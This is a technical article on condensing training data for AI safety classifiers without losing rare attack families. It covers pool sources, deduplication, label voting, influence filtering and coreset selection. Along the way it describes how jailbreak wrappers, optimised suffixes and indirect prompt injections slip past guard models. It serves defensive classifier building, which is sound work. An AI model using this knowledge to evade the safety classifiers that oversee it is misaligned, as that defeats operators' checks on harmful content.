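# Condensing training data for safety classifiers without losing rare attacks

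## What a safety classifier learns from, and what condensing its data means

A safety classifier, also commonly called a guard model, is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use one alongside the main language model to check what users type, what the model answers, or the record of steps an agent has taken (its trajectory). Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on labelled examples, often a hundred thousand or more. Condensing the data means replacing this large collection (the pool) with a condensed set of a few hundred or a few thousand examples. This often reduces average accuracy only slightly or not at all. The danger is that attacks with only a handful of examples in the pool can disappear from the training data while the average score hardly changes.

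### One example, one verdict

Meta's Llama Guard models have the usual design. In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), the input is either a user's prompt alone or a prompt together with the model's response. The output is a short text, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the content categories that the input violates. A training example is therefore a text labelled with the correct verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives the examples "How to make a bomb", labelled unsafe, and "How to make a cake", labelled safe. The team generated such pairs so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

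Real pools also include metadata about each prompt. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) store each prompt with an identifier, its source dataset, its language, its licence and a provisional category. The source column is worth keeping if the pool will be condensed later, because it is often the quickest clue to the type of attack.

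The data used to train a safety classifier usually doesn't include the written safety policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content. Where the examples don't cover a case, the classifier extrapolates. OpenAI's alternative is a reasoning model that reads the policy each time it classifies content. Labelled training sets are still useful, however, because OpenAI concedes that the reasoning model takes a lot of time and computing power and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform it.

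Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of unsafe inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs it flags. If a classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, and 1 percent of live traffic is attacks, then out of 100,000 prompts it catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 2,970 harmless prompts. More than three quarters of its alarms are false, so a gain in recall means little unless we also know how the false-positive rate changed.

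Recall also differs from one kind of attack to another. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, such as role-play, encoding, or instructions planted in a document. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, sorts malicious inputs into four broad families:

- harmful requests, which simply ask for restricted content;
- jailbreaks, which use role-play or framing to get round a model's safety training;
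- prompt injections, which hijack a model's instructions, sometimes from inside an email or a tool's output;
- extraction attacks, which try to draw out hidden system information.

In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard flagged 97.4 percent of the harmful requests and 27.4 percent of the indirect injections. A combined recall figure would depend mostly on the proportion of each in the test set.

### Where the pool comes from

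Safe prompts are easy to find. Fomin took them from Dolly and OpenOrca, two public collections of ordinary instructions, and from the Enron email archive, among other places. Unsafe prompts come largely from red-team and jailbreak collections, which people or programs produce by attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Fomin's full pool combines 18 datasets and has about 105,000 samples, 47 percent of them malicious. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) assembled a pool of 120,021 samples, 75,250 of them safe. They started from public attack sets and added variations made by scripts (swapped tokens, adversarial suffixes), attacks written by a language model, and borderline cases written by human annotators.

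Training data also comes from logs of real use. *ExpGuard* (2026) combines human-written safety datasets with prompts from large public interaction logs, and a company with its own product can sample its production traffic. But a growing share of the data is synthetic. According to *GSPR* (2025), the widely used WildGuard data is 87 percent synthetic and only 11 percent real interactions between people and language models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open-source language models to write risky prompts paired with similar harmless ones. The Qwen Team's training set of 1.19 million samples mixes human-annotated and generated data and uses machine translation to cover 15 additional languages.

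### The pool's mix is not the threat distribution

The threat distribution is the mix of attacks that the classifier will encounter in use. The way people build training pools does not ensure that the pool's mix matches it. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 samples to keep the computation manageable. The resulting pool holds 10,114 samples from two datasets built around a password-guarding system prompt, and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions planted in the tool calls of AI agents. This ratio of roughly ten to one comes from the sizes of the public files rather than from how often attackers use each method.

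The training data also depends on what is available. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues note that self-harm is sparse in public data and that no public corpus of corporate leaks exists. Licences kept another 22,332 of their prompts out of any model meant for deployment. The team also deliberately excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks, which is reasonable for their project but could mislead anyone who reuses the data without noticing the exclusion. Public injection datasets are narrow as well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that the deepset collection covers injections typed directly as standalone prompts, while BIPIA covers instructions embedded in a host document, so a builder who omits either dataset may miss a whole family of attacks.

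Even the plain ratio of safe to unsafe examples is a matter of choice. At Google, Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report that clickbait makes up under 1 percent of ads in production traffic. Their crowdsourced training sets contained about 5 percent positive examples, and the sets they curated with experts ended at about 40 percent. Neither training mix is wrong, since a classifier needs enough positives to learn from, but the choice has effects. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an even split, made its model more permissive on borderline cases. (Its description of a later training step implies the opposite direction, so the safer reading is that the ratio moves the boundary.)

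Attackers change their methods. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces jailbreaks from handwritten prompts, through prompts generated by other language models or optimisation programs, to indirect attacks that hide the intent and multilingual attacks that translate the request into languages where models have had little safety training. A training pool frozen at any point in that history lacks the attacks that came later. Fomin's results suggest that a change of dataset is enough to worsen a classifier's performance. With training and test samples from the same datasets, the classifier ranked a random attack above a random safe prompt 99.6 percent of the time. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2 percent.

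So the number of examples a family has in the pool is a poor measure of its importance. Below, "rare attack" means a family with very few examples in the pool, however common or severe it may be in use.

### Three practices called "data distillation"

The phrase "data distillation" covers three different operations, and a reader who meets it in a paper should check which one the authors performed.

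**Selecting a subset.** The builder keeps some of the real examples, which researchers call a coreset, and drops the rest. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) defines a coreset as a subset of M examples from a pool of N, with M far smaller than N, such that a model trained on the subset generalises like one trained on the whole pool. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) cut its raw pool to roughly 1,000 samples this way to train a classifier that judges the trajectories of AI agents. A person can read every remaining example and trace it to its source.

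**Dataset distillation** builds the small set from artificial examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation, describes the aim as a compact synthetic dataset, often orders of magnitude smaller than the original, that can train a model to comparable performance. An optimiser adjusts the synthetic examples directly until training steps on them resemble training steps on the full data.

**Having a large model label data for a small one** is a form of knowledge distillation, in which the small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of the large one (the teacher). It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of examples.

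SELFDEFEND used the phrase "data distillation" for the labelling practice. Wang and colleagues wanted a cheap open model that could detect jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They took the opening human prompts from 38,961 red-team conversations that Anthropic had released in 2022. They had GPT-4 process every prompt twice, once to identify the harmful part of the text and once to identify the intention behind it. The answers became the labels in two training sets, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on each. This process distilled GPT-4's judgement but did not reduce the number of prompts.

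Their results also give an early picture of how a gap in the training data affects a classifier. The training prompts were all in English. The model trained on the harmful-part labels missed 22 percent of attacks on average, though the average doesn't show how widely the rate varied. The model missed only 4 to 8 percent of attacks from GCG, a program that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, but 71 to 75 percent of the prompts in MultiJail, a multilingual set. Some of the MultiJail failures may come from Llama 2's own weakness outside English.

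This practice is still in use. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts for training a group of much smaller student models. In the Qwen Team's variant, "label distillation", models trained on one half of the data correct the labels in the other half. A builder can combine the practices, for instance by having a large model label the pool and then selecting from it, but "condensing" refers only to selecting or synthesising a smaller dataset.

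### What a smaller set buys

Condensing the data can save the most in labeling. Krause and Chang went from 100,000 crowdsourced labels to fewer than 500 from experts. But builders save this work only if they choose the examples before paying people to label them, which rules out selection methods that need a label on every example in the pool.

Faster training is only a modest benefit of condensing data, at least for small classifiers. Datta and Rajasekar trained models of roughly 230 to 640 million parameters on their 120,021 samples, and each run took between one hour and a little over four on a single GPU. Cutting that to minutes matters little for a single run, but it helps a team that fine-tunes a much larger model or trains dozens of versions, for example to test how well the classifier detects each attack family when that family is left out of the training data.

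Policy changes are where a small set helps most, in my view of the costs rather than any one experiment's.

OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes, and Krause and Chang add that in the worst case it needs a completely new dataset. Somebody has to decide which old labels still apply under the new policy. At 30 seconds a prompt, one reviewer can reread 1,000 prompts in a little over eight hours, while 100,000 prompts would take more than 800 hours.

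The same arithmetic applies to wrong labels. The Qwen Team says that its training data still contains annotation noise. Datta and Rajasekar found that the WildGuardTest benchmark labels a plainly academic prompt about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak. People can check a thousand examples for such errors, but condensing the data improves the labels only if someone does the checking or the selection method filters errors out.

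Condensing the training data does not make the deployed classifier faster, because a model with a given number of parameters does the same work on each prompt whether it learned from 1,000 examples or 100,000. Speed and memory use depend on the model. For example, Fedorov and colleagues shrank a Llama Guard model from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes by removing layers and neurons, storing the weights at lower precision and trimming the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20. They used knowledge distillation to recover lost quality. The student model from da Cruz Filho and colleagues learned from tens of thousands of prompts, yet it needs only about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor.

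### A pool of 100,000 prompts

The calculations from here on use one example. A team has a pool of 100,000 prompts, of which 60,000 are safe and 40,000 are attacks. One attack family has only 100 prompts. The team wants a condensed set of 1,000 prompts.

| Group | Prompts in the pool | Places in a proportional cut to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 60,000 | 600 |
| All other attacks | 39,900 | 399 |
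| The rare family | 100 | 1 |

The numbers are invented but typical. In the training data of *AprielGuard* (2025), 131,196 of 327,714 samples are unsafe, also 40 percent. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), one source of jailbreak prompts supplies 78 of the 200,314 training examples.

The single place in the last row is an average, so a random draw may well include no example of the rare family. The usual score would barely register the loss. Overall recall is the recall on each family weighted by that family's share of the attacks:

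$$R = \sum_f w_f \, r_f$$

Here $w_f$ is the share of family $f$ and $r_f$ is the recall on it. In a test set with the pool's mix, the rare family's share is 100 out of 40,000, or 0.25 percent. If recall on it falls from 90 percent to zero and nothing else changes, overall recall drops by 0.225 percentage points, which most teams would attribute to chance. If the family makes up 5 percent of the attacks in use, the same failure lowers overall recall on those attacks by 4.5 points, twenty times as much.

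## Taking inventory of the pool and removing duplicates and wrong labels

At the start, a team usually doesn't know which prompts belong to the rare family, although the table of the 100,000-prompt pool treats those 100 prompts as known. Public datasets label prompts as safe or unsafe but often don't record the technique behind each attack, so routine cleaning can remove a whole family before anyone knows it was there. The team should therefore count what is in the pool before deleting anything.

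### Where each example came from

The first step is to record each example's source file, the column that held its text and any filter the team applied when importing it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, includes such a record for its public red-team sources in an appendix, with counts ranging from 97 requests in JailbreakBench to 48,429 in WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak requests came from the "vanilla" column, which holds the plain requests without any disguise. Anyone who reused those rows as jailbreaks because of the dataset's name would have tens of thousands of harmful requests but no disguised attacks.

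A company that samples its own traffic also has to decide which traffic to sample. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google classifier for ads that become offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. The team sampled both ads that users had seen and ads that existing filters had rejected. A sample of only served ads would have left out the offensive cases that the existing filters already caught, so the new model could not have been trained on them.

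The same gap appears when a chatbot company replaces an old safety classifier, because the log of answered conversations doesn't include the prompts the old one blocked. Blocked traffic alone is no better, because it contains only the harmful prompts the old classifier could recognise, along with its false alarms.

In a live test, Google's finished system cut offensive pairings by more than 80 percent without changing the false-positive rate. We can't tell from this result how much the sampling contributed, because the team had also changed the model and the way it produced labels.

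### Tagging and counting

A jailbreak has two parts, the harmful request and the text that disguises it (the wrapper). The request needs a tag for its harm topic, such as weapons or fraud, and the wrapper needs one for its attack family.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* shows why the wrapper and the request should stay separate. Its jailbreak data put the same wrapper around pairs of requests with different labels, and each request kept its label, so the wrapper gave no clue to the label. If wrappers surround only harmful requests, a classifier can learn to flag the wrapper and ignore the request. The inventory should therefore count the safe examples in each wrapper too. It should also note each source's labelling rule, because some datasets treat every jailbreak attempt as unsafe, even when the request inside is harmless. Merging datasets with different rules puts opposite labels on the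 same kind of text.

Most of the tagging takes little work. The source name is enough to tag many examples, such as InjecAgent's injected instructions, and simple scripts can recognise common encodings or identify the language. A language model can tag the rest, with "unknown" as one of its options, and a person should read a sample from every family. AgentDoG 1.5 provides a ready-made taxonomy for agent trajectories.

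Crossing the ten topics with the eight families gives a grid of 80 cells, so the 40,000 attacks in the example average 500 per cell. The rare family's 100 prompts average only ten per cell, and they may all fall in two or three topics. The team should also count the different requests and wrappers in each cell, since 100 prompts made from four templates are much less varied than 100 that attackers wrote separately.

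Where a cell is nearly empty, it's worth searching the unlabelled logs for more examples. Kumar and colleagues linked ads with similar images and landing pages, spread the "offensive" label from known cases to the ads linked to them, and had people label several thousand of these candidates.

### Setting test data aside before any removal

If a team cleans the pool before splitting it, the cleaning also removes disputed and unusual prompts from the test set, which makes the test easier than real use. So the team has to set the test data aside first, and people rather than automatic filters should correct its labels.

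A random split has a different flaw. It puts near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well by remembering them. The usual fix is to group prompts that share a template or a request and keep each group in one set. Grouping by both at once often fails because, if the dataset combines every request with every template, all the prompts end up in a single group. The team then has to choose between splitting by template, which tests whether the classifier can handle new disguises, and splitting by request, which tests whether it can handle new content.

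Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) split their data by jailbreak technique in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the account of Anthropic's jailbreak defence. They kept a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods they had not used to produce training data. Any overlap that remains after the split should be removed from the training data, never from the test set.

In the running example, the 100,000 prompts are what is left once the test data is gone.

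### Three ways to find duplicates

To remove exact duplicates, a script converts every prompt to a standard form, for instance lower case with single spaces, then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result and keeps one prompt per hash. The conversion should change the prompts as little as possible, because some attacks consist of odd capitals, look-alike letters or invisible characters, and removing these turns the attack back into the plain request. If two identical prompts have different labels, a person should settle the label before the script drops either one.

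**Near-duplicates.** A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two prompts share divided by the number of words that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Checking every pair among 100,000 prompts would take about five billion comparisons. MinHash is a shortcut that runs every word of a prompt through a random hash function and keeps only the smallest value. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over 128 such functions is a good estimate of that similarity.

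To avoid comparing every pair, the program splits each prompt's 128 values into 16 bands of eight and compares only prompts that match on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity $s$ is compared with probability $1-(1-s^8)^{16}$, which is 95 percent at a similarity of 0.8 and 6 percent at 0.5.

The table shows the effect of a 0.8 threshold on a few prompts. The template in the last two rows is a role-play script with 200 different words, and for simplicity it shares only the word "a" with the requests.

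| First prompt | Second prompt | Shared words / words in either | Similarity | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to pick a basic door lock without a key | The same, with "simple" for "basic" | 9 / 11 | 0.82 | One removed |
| Explain how to pick a basic door lock without a key | What opens a locked door when the key is lost | 3 / 17 | 0.18 | Both kept |
| Explain how to pick a basic door lock without a key | The same request inside the template | 10 / 209 | 0.05 | Both kept |
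| The lock request inside the template | "Write a fake bank letter asking for a password" inside the template | 200 / 216 | 0.93 | One removed |

In practice, tools usually compare runs of several words instead of single words, which lowers the similarity scores of short prompts. With runs of three words, the similarity of the "basic" and "simple" prompts falls from 0.82 to 0.50. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the tool compares.

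**Duplicates in meaning.** An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. This method can catch the paraphrase about the lost key, which MinHash misses, but it can also match a safe prompt with a similarly worded unsafe one, like the Qwen Team's bomb and cake questions. Embedding-based removal should therefore only compare prompts with the same label.

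There is no standard similarity threshold for near-duplicates, so *Intent Laundering* (2026) compares safety datasets with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not expected to vary much. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used attack set, were near-identical, a far higher share than in GSM8K. A builder can calibrate a threshold the same way, and can also check it by reading 50 pairs just above it and 50 just below.

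### When different attacks look like copies

In the last row of the table, a lock-picking request and a bank-fraud request count as duplicates because they share a template. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would keep both requests, but not if the template were 400 words long, because their similarity would then be 0.96. Jailbreak templates are often long, so this mistake affects disguised attacks much more than plain ones.

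The SAA jailbreak combines a template with a suffix, a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that the SAA prompts released with one jailbreak detector all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the suffix, so a near-duplicate filter could reduce them to a few.

To get more variety, the team built SAA-850, which has 850 requests in a common template, each with its own suffix. Now the requests differ and the template repeats, and a filter that compares whole texts could again delete most of the set. (The requests themselves are also less varied than the number suggests, since 520 of them come from AdvBench.)

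Reducing the 850 suffixes to one could lose useful training data, because a classifier that has seen a single suffix may just memorise it. The suffixes can affect detection even though they look like noise to a human reader. One detector built on Llama 2 caught 11 percent of the SAA-850 prompts with their suffixes and 94 percent without them.

The remedy is to compare requests with requests and wrappers with wrappers.

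- If both the request and the wrapper match, one prompt can go.
- If only the suffix differs, keep several versions, perhaps ten per request.
- If only the template matches, keep both prompts.

A script can separate templates from requests by treating long passages that recur across many prompts as templates. Encoded prompts need decoding before anyone compares their requests.

If the rare family's 100 prompts come from four templates, whole-text deduplication could leave only four prompts, and a proportional cut of the pool to 1,000 would then give the family about 0.04 places instead of one. The team should recount the cells after every pass and read the deleted prompts from any family that shrank much more than the whole pool.

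### Letting language models vote on the labels

Wrong labels are harder to find than duplicates because finding them requires judging the content. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple used several language models for this. The team was training a small classifier, partly on prompts written by another model, and treated every initial label as provisional. Each judging model received a list of safety categories and returned a verdict of safe or unsafe with a confidence level, and the majority verdict determined the label.

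The filter then deleted a prompt if a confident majority of the judges disagreed with its label. It also deleted prompts labeled unsafe when the judges failed to identify the content as unsafe, and the written rule sets no minimum confidence for this case. The procedure therefore deletes prompts labeled unsafe more readily than prompts labeled safe.

The paper doesn't report how many prompts the vote removed or compare results before and after voting alone, so it doesn't show how much voting helped. The gains in its data-cleaning results came from another method, which trains a model so that its errors on individual examples separate into clusters and then drops the cluster with the largest errors. With that method, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard and from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts.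 On ToxicChat, a measure of how well the classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.434.

Disguised attacks are designed to look harmless, so they are the attacks that judges are most likely to mark as safe. A rule that deletes prompts labeled "unsafe" when the judges find no harm in them would then delete correctly labeled attacks.

As a rough test, suppose that three judges each have LlamaGuard's recall from Fomin's comparison (97.4 percent on harmful requests, 27.4 percent on indirect injections) and make their mistakes independently. A majority then recognises 99.8 percent of the harmful requests, so the filter removes almost none of them, but only 18 percent of the indirect injections. If the rare family consists of indirect injections, the filter removes 82 of its 100 correctly labelled prompts. If the judges all make the same mistakes, it removes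 73.

This estimate comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and a team today could reduce the loss by using much stronger judges than LlamaGuard. But the remaining loss will still be concentrated in the families that the judges label least accurately, and the average accuracy of the labels will look better after the deletion than before.

Automatic judges also mark too many answers as harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that HarmBench's grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard, which required harmful content that someone could act on.

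The sensible approach is to sort the prompts by the judges' vote and have a person decide the disputed ones. If the judges disagree on 5 percent of the 40,000 attacks, a person has 2,000 prompts to read, which takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Reading the whole rare family takes 50 minutes, so a person can read all of it regardless of the vote.

Kumar and colleagues did something similar with human raters. They settled conflicts by majority vote and had specialists review likely errors, such as ads labeled offensive that an early model had passed with high confidence. They also tested the raters on unambiguous examples and kept labels only from those who scored well. A test for labeling disguised attacks would also need disguised examples, because a rater can label every clear case correctly and still miss a hidden instruction.

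The labels of a small class are worth checking this carefully before the class is enlarged. In the ads project, oversampling the few offensive examples helped only slightly and often amplified their labeling errors.

### Removing examples that pull the model the wrong way

Another approach uses influence scores, which need no judges and estimate how much training on one example would help or harm the model on others. The program computes the weight changes that would reduce the model's error on a training example and on a trusted example, then checks whether the two changes point the same way. A mislabelled example tends to push the weights in the opposite direction from correctly labelled examples of the same class.

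In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) used such scores to clean SafeWatch, a collection of 2 million videos with mostly automatic labels. They first trained a model on the noisy data, then scored each training video against 644 validation videos. They kept a video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of its own category and not negative on the validation set as a whole.

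The filter kept 48,337 of the roughly 130,000 available videos, or about 37 percent. The team's figure of 2.4 percent overstates how strict the filter was, because it is a share of the full SafeWatch dataset, and the team worked only with the 6.5 percent that is public.

With the filtered data, the complete system's average accuracy rose from 73.9 to 76.7 percent, and its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, rose from 73.6 to 75.3. The gain is believable but small for a test of 535 videos. The smallest category has only 26 videos, so one video in it changes the average accuracy by about half a point.

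Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied a related task, teaching a Llama model when to refuse. They scored 200 training examples and dropped those that mainly affected unintended internal features, which raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points over training on all 200.

The method's weak point for rare attacks is its validation set. SafeWatch's "illegal" category has 30 validation videos. The filter uses those 30 to score a video of an unusual illegal activity, but they may include nothing like it, so the filter can discard a correctly labelled video. Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen to some videos, and since the filter removed about 80,000, that could be many. Their table gives category counts only after filtering, so readers can't see which categories lost the most. A team that adopts the method should report the counts from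 before and after filtering side by side and have a person review low-scoring examples from small families.

### Bad examples in generated data

Synthetic prompts and responses have their own faults. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers largely on text written by language models. They list several practical lessons but warn that they did not test all of them in controlled experiments.

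They advise removing refusals and off-topic text. When a builder asks a model for a harmful answer and the model refuses, the refusal can end up in the training data with an "unsafe" label. This occasionally happens even with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

Embeddings can identify off-topic prompts. Ilin and colleagues kept only synthetic prompts whose similarity to real validation prompts was at least 0.60, and the F1 score on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Their text and formula describe this filter differently. The version in the text compares each prompt with the average of the real examples in its class, and an unusual attack is far from that average almost by definition. The version in the formula is better for keeping rare attacks because it uses the closest real example, so an unusual attack survives if the validation set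 has just one like it.

Low-quality attacks are the other main concern. Sharma and colleagues warn that weak automatically generated attacks may make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful response from a helpful-only model. Such a model rarely refuses, so if the response is harmless, the disguise has usually garbled the request beyond recovery. For their own test prompts, they also compared the answers to the disguised and original requests, and dropped prompts where the two answers had too little in common.

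This check is sound for most families, but its results depend on the model that runs it. If the model can't decode a cipher, every attack in that cipher fails, even those a more capable model would understand and answer. Before deleting a whole family for this reason, the team should repeat the check with the strongest model it can use, and preferably with the one the classifier will protect.

The Anthropic team also recommends keeping supposedly harmless prompts well away from the boundary between safe and unsafe, since prompts near it add noise. This seems to conflict with JavelinGuard's use of borderline cases, but the two are compatible if the problem is unchecked labels. A borderline prompt would then be useful once a person has confirmed its label, since the label on a generated prompt that nobody has read is a guess.

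## Ranking examples by difficulty, quality and coverage

Removing duplicates and mislabeled prompts rarely shrinks a pool of 100,000 prompts to 1,000. The team still has to drop tens of thousands of distinct, correctly labeled prompts, so it needs a rule for choosing which to keep. Some rules favor prompts that are hard for a model, some favor prompts that a language model rates highly, and others select from every kind of prompt in the pool. A rare attack can rank high under one rule and low under another.

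### How poorly a model fits an example

A difficulty score comes from a preliminary model trained on the pool. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score called EL2N, the length of the error vector between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ lists the probability of each label, $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for the other, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over several training runs. If the model gives an attack a 0.97 probability of being unsafe, the error vector is (0.03, −0.03) and its length is about 0.04. If the model gives the attack only 0.30, the vector is (0.70, −0.70) and the score is about 0.99. The maximum score is 1.41, for a prediction that is certain and wrong.

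Paul and colleagues averaged each example's scores over ten training runs, each stopped after a few passes through the data, because scores from a single network worked less well. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photos in ten classes, accuracy rose slightly when they dropped the lowest-scoring half.

Forgetting counts are an older measure than EL2N and take longer to collect. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a switch from a correct to an incorrect prediction on a training example. A model that gets an attack wrong, right, wrong, right, right and wrong at six successive checks has forgotten it twice. Paul and colleagues report that in a run of 200 passes, the counts settled only after about 75.

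The raw forgetting count can misrank rare attacks. A model can't forget an attack it never classified correctly, so that attack scores zero, the same as the easiest prompt in the pool. Anyone who ranks by this count has to move the never-learned prompts to the hard end separately.

The margin is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label, averaged over the training run. A low margin means a hard example. The two attacks above have margins of 0.94 and −0.40 at that moment. For a classifier with only two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the margin at any moment equals $1 - \sqrt{2} \times \text{EL2N}$. The choice between the two measures therefore matters little, because they rank prompts identically at any given moment and differ only in which stages of training they average.

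All three scores require a label on every prompt and at least one training run on the pool. They can still save some computing, because Paul and colleagues found that scores from one network also worked for selecting another network's training data. A team could score its pool with a small classifier and train a larger one on the prompts it selects.

### Why the hardest prompts make a poor small set

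Suppose 1 percent of the pool's labels, or 1,000 of them, are still wrong after cleaning. A good preliminary model predicts a different label for most of these prompts, so they get very high difficulty scores. The errors make up at most 2 percent of a condensed set of the 50,000 hardest prompts, but they could make up nearly all of a set of the 1,000 hardest.

The experiments on images are consistent with this arithmetic. When Paul and colleagues trained on 40 percent of CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when they left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they randomised 10 percent of the labels, they had to leave out more to get the best accuracy.

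*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the difficulty scores with random selection at several sizes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Training on the full data gives 95.2, and guessing gives 10. The last row is the paper's own method, CCS, applied to forgetting counts.

| Rule | Keep 70% | Keep 50% | Keep 30% | Keep 20% | Keep 10% |
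|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Highest EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Most forgotten | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Lowest margin | 95.1 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| CCS | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Keeping the hardest images works as long as at least half of the data stays. When only 10 percent stays, it does far worse than picking images at random. Cutting 100,000 prompts to 1,000 keeps even less, only 1 percent.

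Wrong labels are only part of the cause, because CIFAR-10 has few of them. Easy examples are mostly typical ones, and a small set of hard examples leaves them out. Zheng and colleagues measured this as the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image. With 10 percent of the data kept, the distance was 0.589 for random selection and 0.631 for the most forgotten images. For a safety classifier, a small training set of the hardest examples would contain many borderline attacks and hardly any plain requests for bomb instructions.

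### Dropping the hardest and sampling the rest evenly

Coverage-centric selection, or CCS, still uses a difficulty score but no longer takes the top of the ranking. For a condensed set of 1,000 prompts it works like this:

1. Score every prompt and remove a fixed share of the hardest ones.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Give each band 20 places and fill them at random, starting with the band that has the fewest prompts. If a band has fewer than 20 prompts, take them all and divide the spare places among the other bands.

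The even split gives prompts in sparse bands a better chance of selection. A band of easy prompts might hold 60,000 and a band of hard prompts only 200, yet both get about 20 places. A prompt in the hard band then has a one-in-ten chance of selection, against one in 3,000 in the easy band. If 50 of the rare family's 100 prompts fall into hard bands of that size, about five of those are kept, whereas a proportional cut would keep only one prompt from the whole family.

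But the first step could remove those prompts. A preliminary model that has seen 100 examples of a technique among 100,000 prompts will probably fit them poorly, which puts them among the hardest in the pool. Zheng and colleagues tried several cutoffs and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best cutoff was zero when they kept half of the data, but 30 percent when they kept a tenth. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 50 percent. In the example pool, a 30 percent cutoff removes 30,000 prompts, 300 times the size of the rare family. If the cutoff is chosen by average accuracy, the loss of that family would go unnoticed.

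Unfortunately, the cutoff does much of the work in small sets. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10, even sampling without the cutoff reached 59.4 percent, well below random selection. Removing the hardest 30 percent and leaving out the even sampling reached 80.6, and the two together reached 85.7. (Better coverage can't explain the whole gain, since the average distance to the nearest kept image was 0.592 for CCS, slightly worse than for random selection.)

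The main argument for the cutoff is that hard examples are often mislabelled. If a person has checked every label in the rare family, that argument doesn't apply, and the team can exempt the family from the first step.

### Asking a language model to grade the data

Quality scoring became popular through experiments on chat models. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) recount in *STAR-1* that in 2023 a project called LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully curated examples, with results comparable to those of models trained on much more data. People had to curate such a set, but AlpaGasus automated the judgement by having ChatGPT rate each example's quality.

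STAR-1 selected safety data for quality and coverage. Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. They gave each request and the relevant safety policy to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then gave each response three scores from 0 to 10, for being safe, applying only the relevant rules, and reasoning soundly. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The team reduced these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example from an over-represented source and harm category.

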